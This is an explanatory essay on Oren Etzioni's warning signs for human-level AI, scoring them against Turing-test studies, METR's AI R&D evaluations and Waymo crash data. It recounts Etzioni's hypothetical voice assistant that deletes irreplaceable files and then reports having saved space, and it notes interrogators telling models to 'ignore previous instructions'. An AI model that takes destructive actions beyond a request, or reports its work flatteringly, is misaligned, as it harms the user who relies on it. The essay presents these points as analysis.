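# Oren Etzioni's 2020 warning signs for human-level AI, and whether they have appeared

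## What did Etzioni claim in 2016 and in 2020?

In February 2020, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni published an essay in *MIT Technology Review* titled "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization." He named four abilities that AI systems lacked at the time and argued that gaining any of them would be an early warning of AI as capable as people. Until then, he wrote, worry about AI taking over was premature. He had reached much the same conclusion in the same magazine in September 2016, based on a survey of senior AI researchers.

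Oren Etzioni was the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, a Seattle research institute, from 2013 until late 2022, according to his University of Washington page, *Oren Etzioni, Professor Emeritus*. He still argues publicly about the dangers of AI, as in his 2026 column *Where I agree with AI 'doomer' Max Tegmark*.

### The basic terms

Human-level AI, which many researchers call artificial general intelligence (AGI), means AI with the breadth of a person's abilities rather than skill at one task. AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts of AI progress, restricts AGI to intellectual tasks in its *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms*. Etzioni's version also includes physical tasks. In *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, a 2016 Scientific American interview, his examples of human versatility were playing Go, crossing the street and making a decent omelette.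 The difference matters because one of his four warning signs is a self-driving car.

Superintelligence is the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an intellect far beyond the best human minds in practically every field. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Vincent Müller and Bostrom describe how human-level AI might lead to it. People would build a machine of roughly human ability, that machine would build a better one, and the process would repeat, perhaps at an accelerating rate. This is why debates about superintelligence often become debates about when human-level AI will arrive.

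In the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a machine passes if the person talking to it cannot tell it from a human.

Most of the AI that Etzioni was writing about uses machine learning. In *An Opinionated Glossary of AI* (2026), he describes this as a system learning from data instead of following rules that somebody wrote. His lecture *Is Artificial Intelligence Good or Evil?* (2017) goes through the steps. To tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, for example, people first choose the two categories, collect examples, represent each one as a list of numbers, and attach the correct label. An algorithm then searches for a statistical model that connects the numbers to the labels, so that it can predict the label of the next photograph.

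People also choose the loss function, a formula for how far the model's answers are from the right ones. Training means adjusting the model to reduce the loss. In one common version, the loss on a photograph is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. For a photograph of a cat, the loss is about 0.1 if the model gave "cat" a probability of 90%, and about 2.3 if it gave 10%. Etzioni calls the statistical search "the last mile" of learning because people have done everything before it, and much of his 2020 essay depends on this view.

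### The 2014 argument about autonomy

Etzioni was arguing against fear of AI before his 2016 and 2020 magazine pieces. In 2014 he responded to warnings from Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking in an essay excerpted in the University of Washington's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence*. He wrote that the popular fear of AI "equates intelligence with autonomy". He argued that a program can solve hard problems without having purposes of its own, and compared expecting it to start doing what it wants to expecting a calculator to start making its own calculations.

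In the 2017 lecture he turned this into a two-by-two table of intelligence and autonomy. His example of high autonomy with little intelligence was teenagers drinking on a Saturday night. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, has high intelligence but little autonomy, since it can choose moves but not which game to play. Computer viruses are not intelligent, but they are dangerous because they copy themselves from machine to machine. Etzioni concluded that autonomy is what people should be careful about, especially in weapons.

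This is a decent answer to films about machines that wake up and turn on their makers, but a weaker one to the people who were writing seriously about the risk. *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (World Economic Forum, 2014) said outright that its two writers did not expect AI to "wake up" and want to kill anyone. They worried that a very capable system might kill people as a side effect. They also expected human-level AI later than most AI scientists did, but wanted safety research to start anyway because they thought it would take several decades.

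In his lecture, Etzioni gave a small example of harm by side effect. He imagined asking a voice assistant to reduce the load on his hard drive. The assistant deletes a dataset that took years to assemble, then a funding proposal and all its copies, and reports that it has saved a lot of space. It did as he asked and needed no will of its own to cause the harm, but it lacked the common sense to know what he would count as harm. Etzioni concluded that common sense is very hard to give to machines, and he proposed, among other rules, that every AI system should have an off switch that nothing can override. The example seems to weaken the calculator comparison, but he did not discuss whether it does.

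### The 2016 survey

Etzioni's survey responded to one from 2012 and 2013, in which Müller and Bostrom asked 170 people when machines would match an ordinary person at most jobs. The median answers were a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, points to a weakness in the sample. The largest group, 72 people, came from a conference on artificial general intelligence and tended to give earlier dates than everyone else. Only 29 of the 170 were among the hundred most-cited authors in AI. Etzioni suspected that mainstream researchers would be more cautious.

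Etzioni surveyed fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), who are chosen for their contributions to the field, usually over ten years or more. The association sent 193 of them an anonymous questionnaire on his behalf in March 2016, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019). The questionnaire quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked one question: "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty fellows (41%) replied, including, according to Walsh, Geoffrey Hinton, Ed Feigenbaum, Rodney Brooks and Peter Norvig.

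| Answer | Share of replies | Number of fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni added the last two rows. Anything more than 25 years away was, he said, "beyond the foreseeable horizon", so 92.5% of the fellows had placed superintelligence beyond it. His article came out on 20 September 2016, and Walsh cites it under the title *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*. (AI Impacts, citing the same article three years later, has the milder *Most Experts Say AI Isn't as Much of a Threat as You Might Think*.)

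Within weeks, Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had filled in the questionnaire, objected in the same magazine. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and Russell (2016) added the 67.5% to the 7.5%, which meant that 75% of the fellows expected superintelligence to arrive at some point. They wrote that the headline could just as easily have been that 75% of experts think it inevitable.

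Both sums are correct, and both include the 54 fellows who chose "more than 25 years", an answer with no upper limit. BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* quotes one respondent: "Centuries most likely. But not never." That person counts towards both Etzioni's 92.5% and Dafoe and Russell's 75%.

The more important objection was that a distant date does not remove a risk. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" but was still worried, so Etzioni had in effect counted Russell's answer as evidence against Russell's own view. Bostrom, too, thought the dates in his own survey were somewhat early. Dafoe and Russell argued that most people expect the worst of climate change to be more than 25 years away, and nobody takes that as a reason to ignore it. They also warned about experts who rule things out, citing the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who called the prospect of energy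 from atoms "moonshine" in September 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction.

They also pointed out that, despite the headline, Etzioni had not asked anyone whether AI was a threat. Müller and Bostrom had asked, and more than half of the most-cited researchers who responded saw at least a 15% chance that human-level machines would turn out badly or catastrophically for humanity. That group was small, 29 people by Walsh's count, but their answers are at least relevant to the question.

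Walsh, who had no stake in the dispute, thought it hard to conclude much from Etzioni's survey either way, because the question was ambiguous and the four answers were so coarse. His own poll in early 2017 suggests what the coarse answers may have hidden. He asked 200 AI researchers for the dates by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level machines, the same three-date format Müller and Bostrom had used. The median answers were 2035, 2061 and 2109. The last two dates resemble the cautious answers of Etzioni's fellows, but 2035 is well within Etzioni's 25 years. Superintelligence is harder to reach than human-level machines, so Walsh's numbers do not carry over directly. Still, a fellow with similar views could honestly have ticked "more than 25 years" while seeing a real chance of something much sooner.

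Etzioni later described the survey as if it had asked about human-level AI. In the *Scientific American* interview, he said he had asked the fellows when a computer system would be as smart as people are "in the broad sense", and the interviewer took him to mean that human-level AI was at least 25 years away. But the questionnaire had asked about machines much smarter than the best human brains. A researcher could easily expect human-level AI within 25 years and these smarter machines later, and the survey had no way to record that view.

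Etzioni's reply to Dafoe and Russell, dated 2 November 2016, was short and mostly conciliatory. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He said that they all agreed claims about AI risk should rest on data, and that his article had supplied some. He wrote that time would tell on their remaining differences.

### The 2020 essay

By 2020 Etzioni had tired of arguing about when human-level AI would arrive. He explained why in an October interview with the philosopher John Etchemendy, published by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) as *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (2020). He would say it was a long way off, others would say it could happen in five years, and neither side could prove the other wrong. He wanted to put the matter on "a more empirical footing".

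Etzioni starts the essay by asking what would alert us that superintelligence is near. He calls the warning signs canaries, after the birds that miners once took underground because they collapsed from bad air before the men did. In his metaphor, a canary is a fundamental new capability in an AI program that warns of larger breakthroughs to come, and it collapses when a program achieves that capability.

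He first rules out two possible warning signs. One is the Turing test, which would come too late because, in his view, a machine that passed it would already be human-level AI. He notes that many computer scientists expect superintelligence to follow quickly after that.

Etchemendy disagreed, saying that the programs that had done well on Turing tests used tricks such as changing the subject when they had no sensible answer, so passing need not mean that a program is intelligent. Etzioni agreed that the test as people usually run it measures human gullibility. He had a stricter version in mind, in which the program would first take the whole SAT, the American college entrance exam, including the essay, and only then chat about films and the weather. His exclusion of the test makes sense for that version, but it leaves open what to conclude from a machine that passes the ordinary one.

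The other candidate is winning at games such as Go, poker or the video game Quake III. Etzioni argues that most of the intelligence in such a program came from the people who framed the problem and designed the solution. He credits AlphaGo's win to the team at DeepMind, and told Etchemendy that it was "a human victory". As evidence, he points to how slowly success in one game leads to success at anything else. Even AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that taught itself world-class Go in a few hours, had not broadened its range much since 2017.

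He extends the point to machine learning as a whole, which he thinks has the wrong name. He says machines learn about as much as baby penguins fish, since an adult catches the fish, digests it and puts it in the chick's mouth. Similarly, people decide what the machine should learn and prepare the data, and the machine does the last part of the work.

The first of the four canaries comes from the penguin argument. It is a program that formulates its own learning problems by deciding what to learn, gathering and labelling the data, and choosing the measure of success. Etchemendy thought it the best of the four, and Etzioni called it probably the most interesting. The second is a self-driving car that drives as well as a person. The third is an AI doctor that can do the range of a human doctor's work, well beyond reading scans. The fourth is a limited form of the Turing test, such as a substantive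 conversation with Amazon's voice assistant Alexa on a rich topic.

In early 2020, Etzioni thought none of these was close. He called current systems "idiots savants", each good at one thing, and thought the versatility of a five-year-old was decades away. He described his list as illustrative, so other canaries might belong on it. If a canary collapsed, he wrote, there would be "ample time" before human-level AI to design off switches and settle which lines AI must not cross. He dismissed the argument that even a very unlikely catastrophe deserves preparation now, comparing it to Pascal's wager on the existence of God.

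Etzioni thought talk of the end of the world drew attention away from existing problems, such as AI's effect on jobs and discrimination by the programs used in sentencing and credit scoring. He closed with a remark by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who had compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Etzioni wrote that Ng was "entirely correct" until the warning signs began to appear.

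### From opinion to observation

The 2020 essay makes a better argument than the 2016 survey because events could more easily count against it. The 2016 article relied on the beliefs of eighty people. If superintelligence had arrived in 2030, the fellows would have been poor forecasters, but Etzioni had only reported their forecasts. In 2020 he made a claim of his own, and anyone could see if it failed. Human-level AI might arrive before any canary collapsed, or too soon after the first collapse for anyone to prepare. Or all the canaries might collapse and little might follow for decades, which would make them poor warning signs.

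He set no numbers, though, so "human-level driving" and "substantive dialogue" leave room to argue about whether a given canary has collapsed. He also told Etchemendy that if the canaries do not collapse, human-level AI is still hypothetical and "decades, maybe even centuries" off. That conclusion holds only if these four abilities have to come before human-level AI, and he says little in the essay about why they should.

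Etzioni's practical advice hardly changed between the two pieces. In both, he argued that concern about superintelligence was premature and that the harms of present-day AI came first, but in 2020 he attached conditions to this advice. Aryeh Englander noticed the change that same week and, in a forum post titled *New article from Oren Etzioni* (2020), listed the points on which Etzioni seemed to agree with the people he was criticising. These were that superintelligence would be incredibly dangerous if nobody did anything about it, and that it may be too late to start once human-level AI exists. On Englander's reading, Etzioni would have to worry much sooner if the time between a canary's collapse and human-level AI turned out to be short.

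## Can AI now hold a real conversation and set up its own learning problems?

Etzioni set no pass mark for any of his canaries, so it helps to score each one twice. On a loose reading, a canary has collapsed once AI has the core ability under favourable conditions. On a strict reading, it has collapsed only once AI can do everything Etzioni described. Holding a conversation and formulating learning problems are the two canaries that AI can meet without driving a car or treating a patient.

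### Alexa and the trophy

One of Etzioni's warning signs is an assistant such as Alexa holding "a substantive dialogue on a rich topic". In early 2020, he thought a few minutes of conversation were enough to show how little Alexa or Google Home understood. He told Alexa that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what he should do. Alexa replied, "I don't know that one." Etzioni concluded that Alexa could not reason about the sizes of objects, and so could not work out whether "it" meant the trophy or the carry-on.

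He had adapted the question from a Winograd schema, a kind of test that the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed in 2010 as an alternative to the Turing test. A schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two and contain a pronoun that could refer to either of two things. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the suitcase because it is too large", "it" refers to the trophy, but if "large" is replaced with "small", "it" refers to the suitcase.

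Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, explain why the sentences come in pairs. A program that always picks the nearest noun will get one sentence right and the other wrong, so it scores 50% on a random selection, the same as guessing. Levesque also ruled out sentences that word association could solve. "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast" fails this requirement because "racecar" and "fast" often appear together. People should score close to 100%. In a 2016 competition, no program did much better than chance.

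Etzioni used only half of a pair, so a correct answer from Alexa would have proved little. Its actual answer, "I don't know that one," didn't prove much either, because it didn't show which noun Alexa had picked or whether it had processed the pronoun at all.

Other programs were already much better at this. One reader commenting on the essay online noted that GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, had raised the best language-model score on the schemas from 63% to 71%, against about 92% for people. Those figures were out of date. *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019), a paper from Etzioni's own institute, reported a score of 90.1% on the original 273 schemas. People scored 92.1% in an earlier study and 96.5% in this one. Kocijan and colleagues date the 90.1% to November 2019, three months before the essay appeared. Etzioni probably knew about the work, because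 Sakaguchi and colleagues thank him for his feedback.

But they suspected that programs were scoring well by picking up patterns that the schema writers had left in by accident. To test this, they paid crowd workers to write tens of thousands of new problems and had three other workers check each one. They then used a language model to turn each problem into a list of numbers, and trained batches of very simple classifiers to guess the answers from the numbers alone. Problems that the classifiers guessed correctly at least 75% of the time became candidates for removal.

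About 12,000 problems remained. The best program scored 79.1% on them, and people scored 94.0%. The program needed about 41,000 training examples to reach that score, and with 800 it scored only 59%. This suggests that the original schemas had made programs look better at common sense than they were.

Later models narrowed the gap. *WinoWhat* (2025) lists a score of 87.5% for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, after it had seen only a few examples. By then, however, Kocijan and colleagues, two of whom had helped create the Winograd challenge, had given up on it as a test of common sense. They concluded that a program can solve the schemas without being able to reason about everyday life. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned one of them in 2011 that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and no understanding. The trophy question was therefore a poor example,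 and the canary has to be judged on conversation itself.

### From GPT-3 to the Turing test

Eight months after the essay, Etzioni discussed GPT-3, OpenAI's successor to GPT-2, in his interview with Etchemendy for Stanford HAI. GPT-3 wrote fluent text and some code, but Etzioni said it still could not understand a single sentence as richly as a ten-year-old does. His reason was that a language model calculates how likely each possible next word is, given the words so far. He did not think that doing this over a huge amount of text counted as reading. GPT-3 reminded him of the Logic Theorist, a 1950s program that proved theorems in logic and convinced people that human-level AI was near.

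He did leave open whether predicting words might be another route to intelligence, just as a Boeing 747 flies without being much like a bird. That was wise, because later language models also produce text by predicting what comes next, so his argument would lead to the same conclusion about them however well they talked.

His stricter version of the Turing test is more useful here, because a program can pass or fail it. It starts with the full SAT, which he would not have trusted GPT-3 to take. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored 710 out of 800 on the SAT's reading and writing section and 700 out of 800 on mathematics. These scores cover most of what Etzioni asked for before the chat about films and the weather, but not the writing task, because the College Board had dropped the essay for most students in 2021.

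*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports results from the form of the test that most researchers consider standard. An interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and a program at the same time, for up to five minutes, and then had to say which was the person. If interrogators choose the program half the time, they cannot tell the two apart. The participants, 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online workers, played 1,023 games.

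The researchers tested two language models, GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, each with two sets of instructions. In the basic set, they told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator it was human. In the other, they also gave it the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, they included an older model, GPT-4o, with the basic instructions, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules.

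In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) added a second experiment with 205 new participants and fifteen-minute conversations. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then. The table shows how often interrogators judged each program to be the human.

| Program | 5 minutes, with persona | 5 minutes, without persona | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
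| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% | not tested |
| GPT-5 | not tested | not tested | 59% (with persona) |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 56% | 38% | 56% (with persona) |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 21% | not tested |
| ELIZA | does not apply | 23% | 17% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 seemed human more often than the actual humans did. ELIZA's low scores show that interrogators were not simply guessing.

These results are weaker evidence of understanding. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, but few tried either. Etzioni wanted an examiner who was "careful and methodical and comprehensive", but most of these interrogators just chatted.

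The models also needed the persona, because without it the undergraduates could reliably spot both GPT-4.5 and LLaMa. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that the models can appear human but are less able to work out how. Appearing human often requires knowing less, and one of the better reasons interrogators gave for their choices was that the person didn't know something any AI would know.

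Other experiments have mostly had similar results. *Who are you?* (2026) describes a game in which over 1.5 million people had two-minute chats with either a person or a bot. They recognised bots 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a model passed a Turing test in Finnish, a language with much less training text than English, though it also mentions Turing tests with different results.

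Etzioni's canary requires only that an assistant hold a substantive conversation, which it can do without being mistaken for a person. Current chatbots routinely hold such conversations, whether about the French Revolution or a leaking boiler. In 2025, Amazon began replacing the old Alexa with Alexa+, which runs on large language models.

The dialogue canary has therefore collapsed on the loose reading, probably by the time of GPT-4 in 2023. It has also collapsed on the strict reading, since Etzioni asked only for a substantive dialogue on a rich topic. Someone could still object, as he did about GPT-3, that the program doesn't really understand what it is talking about. But he proposed the canaries to get away from disputes like this one, which nobody could settle.

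### The learner driver

Etzioni's other keyboard canary is harder to score because it combines several abilities. His example is a teenager learning to drive, who does for herself everything that the adult penguins do for the chick in his comparison. The table lists her steps beside the corresponding work in machine learning.

| Step | The learner driver | In machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a goal | Wants to be independent of her parents | Decide what is worth learning |
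| Make a plan | Takes lessons and practises at weekends | Choose a method and a series of experiments |
| Set a target | Wants to get better at parallel parking | Define the loss function or another measure of success |
| Collect and label data | Notices that the angle was wrong this time | Gather examples and attach the right answers |
| Use feedback | Learns from the instructor how to use the mirrors | Change the data or the method after seeing the results |

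In 2020, Etzioni wrote that machines could not "even remotely" do any of this. His claim was weak on labelling, because nobody labels the text that language models learn from. The right answer at each point is the next word. A critic who answered the essay paragraph by paragraph made a similar point about GPT-2. Its developers had given it a large part of the internet to read, which the critic thought involved less spoon-feeding than an ordinary education. People had still decided that the model should predict words and chosen the loss function that rewarded it for doing so.

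Researchers had also written programs that could do some of the other steps separately, such as designing a network or learning a loss function. They had paid far less attention to automating the choice of problem.

A single system can now carry out most of the steps in sequence. An AI agent is a model that can work through a long task by itself, running code and reacting to the results. Several benchmarks now test whether agents can train other models. OpenAI's MLE-bench, for example, uses 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a given dataset. The agent has to prepare the data, choose a method, train a model and improve it. But the competition supplies the question, the training data and the measure of success, so somebody else has already formulated the problem.

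Some agents get more freedom. In 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI gave its AI Scientist system the broad theme of a workshop at a machine-learning conference. The system proposed hypotheses, wrote the code, ran the experiments and wrote up the results. Sakana's staff picked three of the papers to submit, and reviewers scored one highly enough for it to be accepted. That paper reported a failed attempt to make a network better at combining what it had learned by adding a new term to the loss function. The research was modest, but the system had formulated a learning problem, including the loss function, within a theme that people set.

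### METR's evidence

The most recent evidence comes from METR, an independent organisation that tests what AI models can do. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measures progress by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. On METR's mostly software-based tasks, the horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. The models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried METR's coding and optimisation tasks.

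That covers much of the work of getting from a learning problem to a trained model. METR also tested work that depends more on judgement, where the models did much worse. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

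The failure at designing evaluations is particularly relevant to Etzioni's canary because it involves deciding which ability is worth measuring and what would count as success, two of the things he wanted a machine to do for itself. The judges were demanding, since they design evaluations for a living, and one bad result does not show that models can never do this. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

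This kind of work has lagged, plausibly because its results are hard to score. Developers have improved models at coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes it more likely to give the kinds of answers that scored well. This works well when a computer can check the answer straight away, but it may take months to find out whether a new research direction is good, and people may disagree even then.

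METR also studied what happens when a company uses these models to build the next ones. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), they estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

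Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks, METR estimated the company's models had recently improved 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. When it included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4 times, and METR was unsure why. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

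Anthropic has its own warning sign, a threshold meant to give early notice of automated AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed that threshold.

A speed-up of this size is strong evidence that AI is doing much of the work of machine learning at one leading company, but weaker evidence that AI formulates the problems. The pace of progress could easily double even if researchers alone decided what the next model should be good at and agents did everything after that.

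### Who decides what to learn

On the loose reading, the warning sign for learning appeared in 2025 or 2026. An agent can now turn a broad goal into a specific learning problem, gather or generate the data, choose a loss function, train a model and change its approach when the results are poor. Etzioni's claim that machines could not come close to doing these things is no longer true.

On the strict reading, this warning sign has not yet appeared. Etzioni's learner starts with something she wants to learn, and in the interview with Stanford HAI he described a program that would itself choose something it wanted to learn. In all of the examples above, people still set the overall goal, even when they let the agent choose a hypothesis. METR's results also suggest that models are not yet good at judging which questions are worth asking. The critic who defended GPT-2 agreed with Etzioni that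 this was a good warning sign and expected it not to appear for at least ten years, until 2030 or later.

However, the strict reading may be the wrong test. If intelligence and autonomy are as separate as Etzioni argued in 2014, a machine could match people at every intellectual task and still need somebody to tell it what to learn, so human-level AI could arrive without this warning sign appearing. A better test would not require the AI system to have a personal wish to learn. It would measure whether the system, told only to make itself more useful, could choose learning problems as well as a good researcher does. METR's evaluation-design task is close to that test, and so far the models have failed it.

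## Can AI now drive and practise medicine as well as people do?

Etzioni's other two canaries, the self-driving car and the AI doctor, require AI to work where a mistake can kill someone. For both, he required more than a good safety record or exam result. He wanted limited self-driving cars on the road as soon as they reduced accidents, but wrote that this canary collapses "only when human-level driving is achieved". Reading medical scans was not enough for the AI doctor canary, though he thought AI already did that better than people.

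### Waymo's crash record

Etzioni worried about how self-driving cars would handle unusual situations, such as a person in a wheelchair crossing the street. The best evidence on how they do comes from Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, and runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States. Its cars carry passengers with nobody at the wheel.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, according to the company. They were in 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same places. They were in about 3 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, 95% fewer than the 58 or so that human drivers would have had over the same distance.

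To estimate the human rate, Waymo's researchers started with police crash records and official mileage figures for the areas where the cars operate, counting only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. They then gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, because busy districts have more crashes. Finally, they raised the human injury rate to allow for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without this last adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

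The table shows the main types of crash in which someone was hurt.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

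Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so the second row includes those in which another driver hit one of its cars from behind. There is no separate category for wheelchair users, but the pedestrian figure is at least encouraging.

The method comes from peer-reviewed papers by Waymo's researchers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises the earlier results, including an 80% lower rate of injury crashes over the first 7.1 million miles. The advantage has therefore persisted as the mileage has grown almost fortyfold.

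The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that car insurers fund, made its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers went through the crash reports that self-driving companies had filed from 2021 to 2024 and kept those serious enough that a reasonable person would have called the police. A crash counted if an airbag had gone off, for example, but not if somebody had complained of pain and then left. Collision Repair Mag gives the totals: 64 Waymo crashes in almost 50 million driverless miles, and 900,509 crashes in about 222 billion miles of human driving. The comparison then takes three steps:

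- Waymo had 64 ÷ 50 = 1.28 crashes per million miles.
- Human drivers had 900,509 ÷ 222,000 = 4.06 crashes per million miles.
- 1.28 ÷ 4.06 is about 0.32, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower.

At the human rate, 50 million miles would have produced about 203 crashes instead of 64. Chance could explain only a little of that gap. The 95% range for a count of 64 is about 49 to 82, which puts the reduction between 60% and 76%.

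The IIHS researchers found a reduction of 81% in crashes with injuries, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 4% higher in Austin, but this means little because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there, a distance over which human drivers would average about two crashes.

One possible problem is that robotaxis often drive empty, so there are fewer people to injure, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out. Waymo's reply seems good. The company says it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, including people outside its cars. It adds that crashes in which an airbag went off, which are counted whether or not anyone was in the Waymo, also fell by 82%.

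The human average also includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so beating it does not prove that a car drives as well as a careful person. Waymo says nobody has the mileage data to work out a crash rate for sober drivers alone. Still, careful drivers would need 82% fewer injury crashes than the average to match Waymo's cars.

### Closed lanes and school buses

These figures cover ordinary streets in cities with little snow. They leave out freeways, where 22% of the crashes that human drivers report to the police happen. Waymo's cars have also not driven far enough for a separate comparison of deaths. IIHS classes the cars as Level 4 on the industry's scale of automation, which means they need no supervision under certain conditions. A Level 5 car could drive itself under all conditions, but none exists yet.

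Waymo had started driving on freeways in five of its thirteen operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). On 5 November 2026, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Six days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted the company's permit, calling its freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped using freeways throughout the country. Safety problems had already made it halt freeway rides in California once that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

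*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo also filed two recalls that month, covering all 4,488 of its cars. One was for cars entering closed freeway lanes, and Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) says the company was still working on a fix. The other followed a collision at an intersection where a police officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions, but then something briefly blocked its view of the officer.

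Stopped school buses have been a longer-running problem. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because cars that had stopped for a bus sometimes set off again while the bus's red lights were still flashing, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the federal road safety regulator. Austin's school district had documented 19 cases of Waymo cars passing its buses illegally. In one, NPR (2025) reported, a student was still in the road. In November 2026 the regulator began investigating whether the software update had worked, because most of the violations it knew of had happened after the update.

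The number of recalls is a poor measure of how well the cars drive. The cars all use similar software, so one fault can lead to a recall of the whole fleet, and the remedy may be an update that takes no car off the road. People also drive past stopped school buses, and the reports from Austin don't include a rate for human drivers for comparison.

For Etzioni's question, the kind of mistake a self-driving car makes matters more than how often it crashes. Closed lanes, hand signals and school buses are unusual enough to test whether a driver understands what is going on, but ordinary enough that any licensed driver should manage them. Mistakes in these situations have little effect on the crash rate, because the situations are rare and most of the mistakes hurt nobody. A car can therefore be much safer than a person on average and still be worse at understanding what is going on, which is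 what Etzioni was asking about.

A company can also lower its crash rate by avoiding difficult driving. In April 2026, after problems with flooded roads, Waymo stopped its cars from driving in more of the conditions in which they might meet a flood on a fast road, as an interim remedy, according to NHTSA (2026). This was sensible, but it did not make the cars better at recognising deep water.

In uncommon situations, Waymo's cars can also request information about their surroundings from a remote worker. Waymo says an outside audit found that its cars still count as autonomous under the industry's best practices. Remote help has limits, though. During power cuts in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped in traffic and caused gridlock, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?*. Waymo said afterwards that its cars were able to treat a dark traffic light as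 a four-way stop, but that so many had requested confirmation from staff at once that a backlog built up. Whether the car or a remote worker understood the situation makes no difference to a passenger's safety, but it matters for the canary because Etzioni thought cars lacked the ability to cope with the unexpected.

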